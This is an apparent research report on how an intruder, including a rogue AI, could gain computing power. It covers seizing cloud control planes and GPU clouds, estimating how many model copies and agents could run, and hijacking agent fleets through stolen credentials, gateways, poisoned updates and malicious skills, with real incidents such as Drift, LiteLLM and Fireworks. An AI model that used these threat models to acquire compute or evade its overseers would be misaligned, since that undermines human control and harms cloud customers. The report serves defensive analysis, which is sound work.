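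A provider can therefore close its control plane for days without stopping the machines it controls, which makes it much easier to lock an intruder out. Closing it doesn't stop programs that the intruder has already started, so somebody still has to find and delete them, as Rackspace did. The closure also disrupts customers' work. While Spot's management system was closed, customers could not use it to replace credentials that the intruders might have copied, and on 2 December Acquia's customers still could not register new users themselves.

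### Underneath the virtual machines

Criminals have attacked hypervisors mainly to extort money. A popular target is ESXi, a VMware hypervisor that many companies run on their own servers. In February 2023 the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that ransomware called ESXiArgs had compromised more than 3,800 servers worldwide. Locking files at the hypervisor level disables every virtual machine on a server at once, so the attackers did not have to break into the machines one by one. But the servers belonged to many organisations, and the attackers had to break into each server separately.

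Attackers can repeat such a break-in quickly when many servers run the same hypervisor with the same flaw. A 2014 case suggests how widely one flaw can affect a cloud, although nobody is known to have exploited it there. *Rackspace Joined Amazon in Patching, Rebooting Cloud Servers* (Burt, 2014) reports that Rackspace had to restart servers to fix a flaw in its hypervisor, XenServer, which disrupted about a quarter of its more than 200,000 customers. Amazon restarted servers for the same reason. Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* describes this layer as a growing blind spot for defenders.

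An intruder with enough authority over the management layer may not need to exploit a flaw. Google Cloud describes another intrusion in 2025, which it attributes with moderate confidence to North Korea, at a cryptocurrency company that used Google's cloud. The intruders gained administrator rights over the company's cluster. This gave them much the same power over the underlying machines as breaking out of a container would have, apparently without any attack on the operating system. They used it to reach customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars. They controlled only the machines the company rented, not Google's hypervisors.

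### Does a control plane equal all the chips beneath it?

None of these intruders seems to have been collecting chips either, but the way clouds work sets some limits on how many an intruder could get.

Every account has quotas, which cap how many machines of each type it may run. For the most powerful AI chips, a new account's quota is often zero, and the provider may review a request to raise it. If an intruder has taken over a customer's account, the number of extra chips it can start is

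extra chips = the smaller of (unused quota, idle chips)

Suppose a cloud has 10,000 chips, with 8 in each server. A hundred customers of equal size occupy 9,500 of the chips, and 500 are idle. Each customer has an unused quota of 50 chips.

| Level of access | Chips within reach | Idle chips it could start using | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's administrator account | 145 | 50 | The account's quota |
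| Identity system for all customers | 10,000 | 500 | Idle capacity |
| Provider's control plane | 10,000 | 500 | Idle capacity |
| Hypervisor on one server | 8 | None, if customers occupy the server | Size of the server |

These numbers are illustrative. The 145 is the customer's own 95 chips plus the 50 it could add. The hundred customers' unused quotas add up to 5,000 chips, but an intruder that could act as all of them would still find only 500 idle. An intruder in the control plane might be able to raise the quotas, but that would not create more chips. By this measure, the identity system is worth as much to an intruder as the control plane. To get more than 500 chips, either intruder would have to take some from customers who are using them.

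AI chips are expensive, and providers often install them for a particular buyer. Rackspace (2026) announced a multiyear agreement in November to run Nvidia hardware dedicated to one company, Together AI, from 2027. It said it generally seeks contracts for dedicated capacity and matches its spending to expected demand. A cloud built entirely this way might have almost no idle chips. An intruder there would be taking machines from a company that runs a commercial service on them and monitors their performance.

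Large providers also divide their clouds into regions with largely separate control planes. Some divide regions further into cells, so that a fault or a bad command in one cell doesn't spread to the rest. An intruder in one region's control plane may therefore control only some of the company's chips. Identity systems often span regions because customers want to log in once. This is another reason a signing key can be more useful to an intruder than a control plane. A provider can limit this risk by using separate keys for some clouds, as with the government clouds that the Entra ID flaw probably could not reach.

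Encryption protects data much better than it protects chips. Some customers hold the keys to their stored data, so even the provider cannot read it without their cooperation. An intruder in the control plane might then be unable to copy a customer's files, including any AI models, but it could still wipe the machines and run something else. Customer-held keys also give little protection against an intruder who can act as the customer, since the key system may treat its requests as genuine. UNC6426 decrypted its victim's application keys once it had administrator rights.

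Audit logs shorten the time an intruder has if somebody reads them, though they do not prevent anything. They exposed Storm-0558's intrusion after a month. Starting hundreds of chips also shows up in a customer's bill, in higher power use, and in a shortage of machines for other customers. Criminals who break into cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency often lose access when the owner sees the bill. An intruder in the control plane might be able to start machines that appear on nobody's bill, but the provider would still have 500 fewer chips to sell than its staff expected.

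If a rogue AI held those 500 chips for as long as the Spot intruders had access, it would get about 450 chip-days of work. Three days, roughly the time between UNC6426's first theft and when it was discovered, would give it 1,500 chip-days, and Storm-0558's 40 days would give it 20,000. But holding 500 AI chips unnoticed for 40 days would be much harder than what Storm-0558 did, because that group was reading email, which puts hardly any load on a cloud and displaces no customers.

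## How many copies of a model could run on a seized GPU cloud?

Ilya Sutskever warned about GPU clouds in a post on X in September 2026. He wrote that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity" and asked companies whose AI models are strong at cybersecurity to help protect them. He predicted that the next agents to get loose would "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies", according to Asianet Newsable. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, published in March 2026, had already listed stealing cloud credentials and starting extra copies among the tactics such agents might use.

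In July, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also entered a customer's software at Modal, a cloud for AI work, Fortune (2026) reported. Modal's technology chief said the security gap was in the customer's code, not in Modal's own systems. If so, the agents had access to one customer's software and were far from controlling the cloud.

### How GPU clouds differ from the largest clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out AI chips alongside many other services, and have kept customers apart on shared computers for well over a decade. But many GPU clouds are very young. Voltage Park, founded in 2023, had about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and more than 100 customers by June 2025, according to Blocks and Files' *VAST Data goes to Voltage Park* (2025). *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers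 and rated 84.

SemiAnalysis found in March 2025 that the largest clouds charge more for the same chips and mainly serve established companies. Those companies also rented from CoreWeave, the best-known GPU cloud, but rarely from newer ones. CoreWeave was then the only provider outside the largest clouds that had reliably run clusters of more than 10,000 H100s.

Many GPU clouds give each customer whole servers with full administrator rights. This improves performance and means no other customer shares the server, but it can also give the customer control over hardware that the provider uses to separate customers on the network. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, found at least one server with this problem after checking only a handful of providers. They warn that tampering with this hardware can remain after the provider wipes the server for its next customer.

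SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarises a list of ten risks for AI data centres that Lava Labs, a security research group, published in 2026. The five ranked most severe include tampered firmware, weak separation between customers and insecure remote-management hardware. These five lie below the operating system, so they are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster. Slow patching ranks last because it is the easiest to notice and fix. In November, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, issued its own top ten for neoclouds and AI data centres. The US standards agency NIST has also drafted voluntary security guidance for such sites and took comments on it until 25 September, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026).

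### What testers took over and what they only saw

The best evidence on how well these companies isolate customers from one another comes from SemiAnalysis. Between April and July 2026, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt tested 32 clusters from 25 providers and looked more briefly at many others. They used only weaknesses that were already public, some more than three years old.

Their most serious result came from a provider whose customers shared both machines and management software. Much of the software was more than two years out of date. In an afternoon, the team built an attack that let it run its own commands inside a second customer account, which it also owned. The other customers on the same machines included a company that sells access to AI models, and Nanos and colleagues believe the same attack would have exposed that company's users. vCluster, which makes the management software, replied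 in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had set up the software against vCluster's explicit advice, and SemiAnalysis agrees. The provider fixed the problem after repeated reminders.

At several providers, the team also broke out of a container and gained full control of the virtual machine underneath. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so it is unknown whether they could have.

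Another provider confirmed that its own infrastructure key opened every server in a cluster without a password. The testers did not steal the key, so the finding shows what a thief would gain but is little evidence of how hard the theft would be.

Other findings exposed information but gave no control over any chips. One provider had given customers a monitoring dashboard whose underlying key could read logs and measurements from every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The key could not start or stop anything. On one cluster the testers could see the names of 532 machines and other endpoints on the shared network, and on another they could see 80 machines though they had rented only four. Such lists would help an intruder choose targets.

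SemiAnalysis does not say how many of the 25 providers failed each test, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from its report. The providers were also not a random sample, since they had supplied clusters for a rating. The largest clouds have lapses too. Microsoft's Azure ran an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum in the environments SemiAnalysis tested. Companies may differ most clearly in how they treat outsiders who find flaws. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure rewards for the most serious flaws, while Together AI is the only GPU cloud that the team knows of that pays any reward. When some providers responded slowly or argued, the team told their customers and investors. All of them fixed the problems or confirmed a fix in writing within 90 days.

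The security company Lava found a larger group of more than 2,000 GPU servers with an Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet. They belonged to about 300 organisations and were worth around $100 million, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*. Anyone could see what chips the servers had and how busy they were. On hundreds of them, a flaw also let an outsider crash the tool and perhaps slow down the server's work. Nvidia has released a fix. Neither the exposed tool nor the flaw would have let an outsider run a model on the servers.

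The $100 million comes to only about $50,000 per server. *GPUs, the next frontier*, a set of slides by the security vendor Stealthium, prices a single H100 at $30,000 to $40,000, so most of the servers cannot have held eight such chips. Lava's count also included consumer graphics cards. An intruder who took control of all the servers would have scattered, mostly small machines with 300 different owners.

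Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said that some "top" neoclouds he had spoken to lacked a basic understanding of how to keep customers apart or physically secure a data centre. Asianet Newsable reported that only one looked strong enough for Databricks to consider for its own customers' work. This is one buyer's judgement, and Wendell did not describe any break-in. Nebius, a GPU cloud, had told its shareholders the same month that Databricks chose it after "a rigorous evaluation". CoreWeave says it builds security into its whole cloud, including access management and encryption, and claims on its page about the SemiAnalysis rating that it sets the industry standard.

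### Intruders who did use other people's AI machines

The best example of criminals using other people's AI servers for their processing power dates from 2024. The security company Oligo found that attackers had been inside thousands of AI systems for seven months and had used them to mine cryptocurrency, according to Metro World News' *É relatado o primeiro hackeamento em massa de servidores de inteligência artificial* (2024). They got in through Ray, a popular program for spreading AI work over many machines, whose control panel required no password. Ray's developer, Anyscale, called this a design choice, not a flaw, but promised to add a login. The attackers had to find each exposed system separately, and no single operator could have given them access to all the machines or cut it off.

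Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, kept its research and development machines at an outside cloud provider that it has not named. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals attacked the provider on 23 October 2026, used it to reach Fireworks' machines the next day, ran their own program there and took customers' data. Inc. Russia adds that model weights were also affected and that Fireworks noticed suspicious activity the same day. Fireworks has not said how many chips the program used. The attack it describes looks like data theft, with no sign that the intruders wanted the machines for their own use.

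The same month, intruders had 16 days of access to Brev, an Nvidia platform that developers use to work on rented machines. They may have seen keys that open customers' virtual machines, but Nvidia found no evidence of misuse and replaced the keys, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. Brev was one of at least 14 AI platforms that reported security incidents in October and early November, by the security company Wiz's count. Wiz found that the attackers mainly wanted customers' keys to AI models, as Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports. A thief with such a key can use a model without finding chips to run it.

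Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Cybersecurity Monday* that GPU clouds have become targets. The recorded intrusions support that, but none of these intruders took control of a whole GPU cloud. Sutskever's prediction therefore goes a step beyond anything criminals are known to have done.

### From chips to copies

The calculation below assumes that an intruder has taken over a cloud with 10,000 chips and has a model worth running there. Both the cloud and the model are made up for illustration.

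A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, takes up

10¹² × 4 bits = 500 gigabytes (GB)

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The model fits on one server with 628 GB to spare. Ten thousand chips make 1,250 such servers, which could each load one copy of the model.

The number of agents is much larger than the number of copies, because one loaded copy can work on many tasks at once. It switches between them so fast that each agent appears to have the model to itself. The number of agents per server is roughly

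agents = the smaller of (spare memory ÷ memory per agent, total speed ÷ speed per agent)

Each agent needs memory because the model stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) the agent has read or written so far. The amount per token depends on the model's design. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported about 70 kilobytes per token for its V3 model. An agent 100,000 tokens into a long job would then need 7 GB, and about 90 such agents would fit in the spare 628 GB. DeepSeek put the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 516 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the same space would hold only 12 agents.

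DeepSeek published figures on the speed of its own service over one day in early 2025. An average of about 227 servers, each with eight chips, produced 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, or about 8,600 tokens per second per server. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each server could serve about 400 users at once. Their conversations were much shorter, averaging about 5,000 tokens, so memory was not the limit.

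An H200 is a better chip than the ones DeepSeek used, but the trillion-parameter model is larger than DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek's engineers had tuned their system carefully. The figures of 90 for long jobs and 400 for short jobs are therefore rough.

| Usable share | Chips | Servers | Agents on long jobs | Agents on short jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,250 | 112,000 | 500,000 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 312 | 28,000 | 125,000 |
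| 5% | 500 | 62 | 5,600 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 12 | 1,100 | 4,800 |

The 5% row matches the earlier example of a cloud with 500 idle chips. A real cloud could give an intruder more or fewer. SemiAnalysis saw many idle chips in the monitoring data from the provider with the overly powerful key. Customers had presumably rented some of those, so even a cloud that has sold all its chips may have idle ones. But unsold chips may find a buyer quickly. Nvidia, for example, can buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity under a $6.3 billion agreement.

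The idle chips would also have to be grouped on the same servers. If they were scattered two to a server, no server would have enough free memory to load the model on its own. The largest blocks of chips may also be the hardest for an intruder in the provider's systems to use. Frontier AI companies generally rent whole clusters and give the provider's staff only read access, according to Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt. The intruder could perhaps wipe and reuse those servers, but the customer would notice at once.

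Memory can matter more than the number of chips. Voltage Park's 24,000 H100s made up 3,000 servers, more than twice as many as in the example, but each H100 has only 80 GB. After loading the model, each server would have 140 GB left, enough for 20 agents on long jobs. The whole cloud would hold 60,000 agents, about half as many as the example's smaller cloud with newer chips. If the intruder spread each copy of the model over two servers, each pair would have room for about 111 agents, or roughly 167,000 in total. Half as many copies would then run nearly three times as many agents, so the number of copies is a poor guide to how much work an intruder could do.

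### One provider's share of the world's chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the 10,000-chip cloud would have been about 0.07% of the total, and Voltage Park's chips 0.16%. Epoch AI also found that the total was more than tripling each year. If that continues, the total will be close to 50 million by the end of 2026, and the same 10,000 chips will be about 0.02% of it.

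Seizing one of the largest GPU clouds would provide much more computing power. CoreWeave's revenue was $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Stealthium's slides put the low end of revenue per chip at $5 an hour, and at that price CoreWeave's revenue would pay for about 236,000 chips running day and night. Large customers often pay less per hour, so the real number could be twice as high. Either way, CoreWeave probably had about 1% or 2% of the world's AI computing power.

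A single customer can now rent more than the 10,000 chips in the example cloud. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once it has everything it contracted for. At $5 per chip per hour, this would rent about 850,000 chips, or 85 times as many. An intruder that could use 5% of the example cloud would have 500 chips, too few to outwork a frontier AI company or train a competitive new model in a few days.

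An intruder with 5,600 agents on long jobs would have a large workforce by the standards of a hacking group. A shortage of skilled workers was probably one reason the SolarWinds intruders spied on fewer than 100 customers. An intruder with 5,600 agents could assign 56 to each of a hundred victims, if its model was skilled enough and nobody switched off the servers first.

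## What can one shared credential open across a fleet of AI agents?

An intruder that wants thousands of working agents could take over existing ones instead of seizing a cloud to start its own. Companies and consumers already run many agents that have accounts to work in and use chips someone else pays for. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half. In December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

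Those Muse accounts wouldn't all have an agent running at once, but if only 0.1% did, 10,000 agents would be running, nearly twice the 5,600 that could do long jobs on 500 seized chips. What the agents share determines how much of such a fleet an intruder could use.

### Permissions and work

Each of the four things that an agent fleet may share would give an intruder something different.

| What the agents share | What a compromise gives | Who does the intruder's work | How the owner ends it |
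|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The accounts and data it opens | The intruder | Cancels the credential |
| Gateway | Keys to AI models, often for many teams or customers | The intruder, using models that others pay for | Replaces every key |
| Source of updates or instructions | Influence over what each agent does | The agents | Withdraws the update and cleans each machine |
| Underlying model | Influence over how every copy behaves | The agents | Restores an earlier version |

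An intruder with a stolen credential has the agents' permissions, so it can read the same files and enter the same accounts. It must do the reading itself, while the agents carry on with their normal jobs. An intruder that changes the agents' instructions can have them search the files and send back the results, using chips that it does not have to find or pay for.

A rogue AI with few chips would gain more from directing a fleet of agents than from copying their permissions. Directing them would also make it easier to catch, because the agents would be doing things their users had not asked for and often recording those actions in logs. An intruder in control of a running gateway might be able to both direct the agents and copy their permissions, since the agents' requests and the model's answers pass through it.

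### Credentials that a vendor holds for its customers

Drift is a chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Its owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, connected Drift to customers' other systems, mainly the Salesforce databases where they keep client records. Salesloft stored the tokens that gave Drift access to each customer's database. Intruders had access to Salesloft's source code by March 2025, and they later reached the cloud account where Drift ran and took the tokens.

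From 8 to 18 August 2025 the intruders used those tokens to copy customers' records. Google's threat researchers estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare and several other security companies were among them. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

The intruders used the permissions of Drift's agents through their own software, without ever giving the agents instructions. Most victims lost business contact details and the text of support requests. People sometimes paste passwords into support requests, so the intruders searched the text for more credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen data, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

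The Drift tokens were separate, but Salesloft stored them together. At Qubole, a data-processing service, a single vendor account could give access to several customers. Qubole's customers had created roles in their own AWS accounts, each with certain permissions, that Qubole's account could take on to do work there. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an intruder who, between 14 and 26 October 2026, used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole. The intruder took on the roles at several customers, copied data and secrets, and tested other credentials found there. The case did not involve AI agents, but companies can connect an outside vendor's agents to their clouds in the same way.

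### Gateways and the TeamPCP campaign

A company that uses models from several AI developers often sends all its agents' requests through one gateway. The gateway holds the company's key for each developer, so the agents do not need copies. It can also record and limit what each agent spends. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site where Python programmers get software. The added code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from machines where it ran. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports that they were available for 46 minutes and downloaded 46,996 times. It also found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a tampered version.

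The download count does not measure the number of victims. An automated system may download the same package many times, and one of the two versions, which accounted for 14,532 of the downloads, ran its malicious code only where someone started the gateway part of the program. Some of the gateways holding the most keys may have been unaffected, because LiteLLM says its hosted service and its official ready-made installation never used the tampered versions. The attack might have lasted longer if the other version had not contained a mistake that made it start endless copies of itself, which drew attention.

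LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used while building its software. A group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy a few days earlier, and Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) links the group to attacks on two more tools, KICS and Telnyx. The European Commission also used the compromised scanner. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that intruders used a stolen AWS credential to copy data about websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service.

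The intruders took 340 gigabytes. The Commission's alerts went off on 24 March, five days after the break-in, and the Commission cancelled the access the next day, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The credential gave the intruders management rights that might have let them into the Commission's other AWS accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they had entered those accounts. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also confirmed a breach that came through LiteLLM, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

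Removing a bad package does not invalidate the credentials it has already copied. According to Business Standard, the security company CloudSEK said the campaign was still active months later and warned that stolen credentials can work for weeks or months unless their owners replace them.

Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor their AI products, is a clearer case of one store holding many customers' keys. Intruders got into one of its AWS accounts, and the company noticed suspicious activity on 4 May 2026. It locked the account and told customers to replace their keys (Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*). Jaime Blasco, technology chief of Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that the affected customers probably included Box, Dropbox and Stripe, and that every such tool becomes a "credential warehouse". Blasco was judging who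 was likely to have stored keys there, and the intruders may never have used the exposed keys.

Other attackers have looked for gateways. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon found records from AI agents that spent about a month in October and November 2026 stealing keys to AI models. The agents listed hundreds of targets, including LiteLLM gateways, but Amazon stressed that they had not necessarily broken into all of them.

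### Updates and instructions

Amazon Q is a coding agent that programmers can add to their editor as an extension. In July 2025 an outsider altered version 1.84 to instruct the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The altered version was available from 17 to 19 July. The extension had nearly a million installs, though many users would not have updated in those two days.

The instruction apparently did no harm. According to TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security*, Amazon said a syntax error would have stopped it from working, while someone claiming to have written it said they had deliberately disabled it and only wanted to expose Amazon's poor security. Amazon traced the outsider's access to a build-system token that had more permissions than it should have.

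A working version would have directed agents on many machines, each with its own user's permissions, and the author would not have had to steal any user's password. It was written in ordinary English. David Strauss, chief architect of the web company Pantheon, told TechTarget that almost any text a software project ships could now change how its AI tools behave. A reviewer who checks only the program code could therefore miss a harmful change.

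Agents also get instructions from skills, which are packages that teach them a particular task. Attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, and published the copies under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but after they had gained many installs, the attackers added instructions telling the agent to collect its user's credentials and send them away. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

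The 1.7 million figure is a count of installs, not people. One user may install several skills from the family or the same skill on several machines, and some users may have installed a skill only before it turned malicious. Zenity Labs, the security group that found the campaign, could not say how many people it had harmed. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills they knew about, but copies stay on users' machines until the users delete them, so the campaign has no clear end date.

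Two waves of self-spreading malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, infected software packages in May and June 2026. Such malware steals programmers' credentials and uses them to add itself to the packages those programmers publish. The waves also used the configuration files of coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which gave the malware more chances to run again.

The first wave compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million combined downloads, according to SC Media. The download count measures the packages' popularity and is a poor guide to how many machines the malware infected. OpenAI confirmed that the malware compromised two employees' devices and that the attackers stole a limited number of credentials. The later wave put backdoors in 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft code repositories.

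### From one vendor to three customers

Fireworks AI found a break-in on 6 October 2026, before a separate one on 24 October in which criminals reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. In the earlier break-in, intruders used an employee's credentials to enter the company's internal network, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. They could see keys and passwords that customers had stored with Fireworks for their own use.

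At first Fireworks had no evidence that the intruders had reached customers' datasets, but on 9 November it said they had reached those of some accounts. Greig reports that Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and says the break-ins affected a limited number of accounts. Three large customers have described the effects.

On 7 October an intruder used Fireworks' credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud storage area that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts didn't go off, probably because the credentials were valid. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection immediately. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers, according to Inc. Russia.

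The attack on Fireworks exposed transcripts of AI assistant conversations from about 1% of users of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November, nine days after the second break-in, and Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day.

At Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, the intruder used a key for reading files to reach a channel for updating agents. Cursor had given Fireworks the key to a storage area holding records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that some of the records contained credentials from fewer than 0.01% of customers. The intruder used these to enter some of Cursor's internal services, where it found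 another credential. On 29 October it used that credential to put tampered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's extension marketplace.

The copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received one. The added code was meant to give the attacker lasting remote access, but remote login failed on most machines because the code contained errors and usually lacked the administrator rights it needed (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Even where login failed, the code sent the attacker details about the computer and its user and left the attacker's key behind (Mynavi News, 2026, *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる*). On 1 November, Cursor blocked the last activity it could find.

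The three companies' incidents may not have a single cause. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the public statements and notes that none confirms that one intrusion caused all three.

### When every agent runs the same model

Agents that run the same model tend to have the same weaknesses, so a text that misleads one of them is likely to mislead others. Weaknesses can also carry over between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of characters that made those models answer harmful requests, and some of the strings worked on commercial chatbots. An intruder would still have to get such a text to each agent.

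Changing the model itself would affect every copy at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The update was a mistake, not a break-in, but it suggests how many people a compromise could affect, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, which gives some idea of how fast a developer can undo a change that users notice. A change that affected behaviour only in rare situations could last much longer.

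If the rogue AI is the model the agents share, it does not need to break in to direct the fleet. Every copy may have the same unintended goals, and each already has whatever permissions its user gave it. Cancelling one agent's credential would remove only that copy's access.

### Separate, narrow and short-lived credentials

Security specialists usually advise companies to give each agent its own credential, limit it to what that agent needs, and make it expire quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each with its own accounts on 10 systems, and notices a stolen credential after 10 days, about as long as the Drift intruders were copying data.

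| Design | Agents' access it opens | Systems per agent | Hours it works | Total system-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credential for all agents | 1,000 | 10 | 240 | 2,400,000 |
| A separate one for each agent | 1 | 10 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Separate, and limited to 2 systems | 1 | 2 | 240 | 480 |
| Separate, limited, and valid for an hour | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers are illustrative. Most of the improvement comes from separating the agents, because the fleet is so large. A short credential lifetime helps less if the thief works quickly, and a program may be able to copy a whole database within the hour.

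Thieves have often been slower than that. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) followed two stolen keys that gave access to AI models. Somebody tested both within 30 minutes of the theft, but heavy use of one began only four days later, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. A key that expired after an hour might have passed the test, but it would have been useless by the time the heavy use began. Thieves would presumably act faster if such keys became common.

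Infobae reports that the other key had restrictions, yet one address used it to make about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Whatever the restrictions covered, they did not keep the volume down, as a limit on spending or on the number of requests would have.

Restricting where a credential works can stop a theft completely. The identity company Okta was also a Drift customer, but its Salesforce database accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, so the intruders' attempt to use its token failed. By contrast, Cursor's key for Fireworks could only read one storage area, but that area held other credentials, so the narrow permission did not contain the damage. Companies that limit which files an agent can read also have to check those files for credentials.

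Short credential lifetimes also fail if the intruder can get replacements. AWS roles like those at Qubole's customers give out temporary credentials that expire after an hour by default, but an intruder who could act as Qubole, or who stayed on an agent's machine, could keep requesting new ones. With 1,000 agents and hourly credentials, some system has to issue 24,000 credentials a day. That system would be a high-value target, much like a cloud's identity system, because an intruder who controlled it could obtain all of them.

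Issuing that many credentials takes very little computing power. The larger burdens are probably staff time and interruptions. If the issuing system failed, all 1,000 agents would lose access within an hour. An agent might also have to stop halfway through a long job if it could not renew its credential. At 15 minutes per agent, deciding what each of the 1,000 may do would take 250 hours. A company could sort them into 20 types and finish in 5 hours, but each agent would then have every permission that any agent of its type might need.

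Consumer agents are harder to restrict. People connect a personal agent to their email and payment accounts so that it can act without asking, and few will want to set permissions for every errand. The company running the agents can limit how much each one spends or how many emails it sends in a day. But it would probably also have to store credentials for millions of users' accounts, and separating them helps only if an intruder cannot reach the place where they are all stored.

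## Can stolen access to AI models pay for further theft?

An AI company that sells access to its models gives each customer a key, which the customer's programs send with every request. The company runs the model on its own chips and charges the key's account. Anyone who steals the key can therefore get inference at the customer's expense without seizing chips or copying weights. The thief can also use that inference to run agents that look for more keys. Amazon recorded attackers doing this in October 2026.

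### Selling the access or using it

In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to its own account on Bedrock, an Amazon service that runs models from several developers. Attackers began trying the key within minutes, but heavy use started about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most of the prompts were sexual role-play with invented characters, which suggests that the thief was running a chatbot service at Permiso's expense, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*.

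By 2026 some thieves were checking stolen keys for model access almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), describes a thief who took 53 decoy credentials in six days and tried each one on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds. The thief may have been checking that the credentials worked before selling them, looking for free inference, or finding out what else each credential gave access to. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that after a second attack on the LiteLLM gateway, in October 2026, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials for model access within about four and a half hours.

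SecurityBrief US reports that Google's threat researchers found average marketplace prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. It links the trade to the high cost of the best models. Buyers still pay much less than the official price. Techzine mentions discounts of 40 to 60%, and Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found some of 70 to 90%.

Google also found a server used to sort, test and manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*). Only some were keys to AI services, and in a collection that large, many secrets had probably stopped working. In another case, an intruder in an organisation's cloud used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours.

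### The ARTEX campaigns

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It appeared on GitHub in July 2026, and criminals were using it within weeks, according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language. One AI agent divides the goal into milestones, and a second plans short tasks. Other agents carry out the tasks and record their findings, which the planner uses to choose the next tasks. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. The program quickly and tirelessly tries variations on familiar ones.

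ARTEX has no model of its own. Its operators connect it to outside models, so somebody has to pay for the inference at every step unless the operators run a model themselves.

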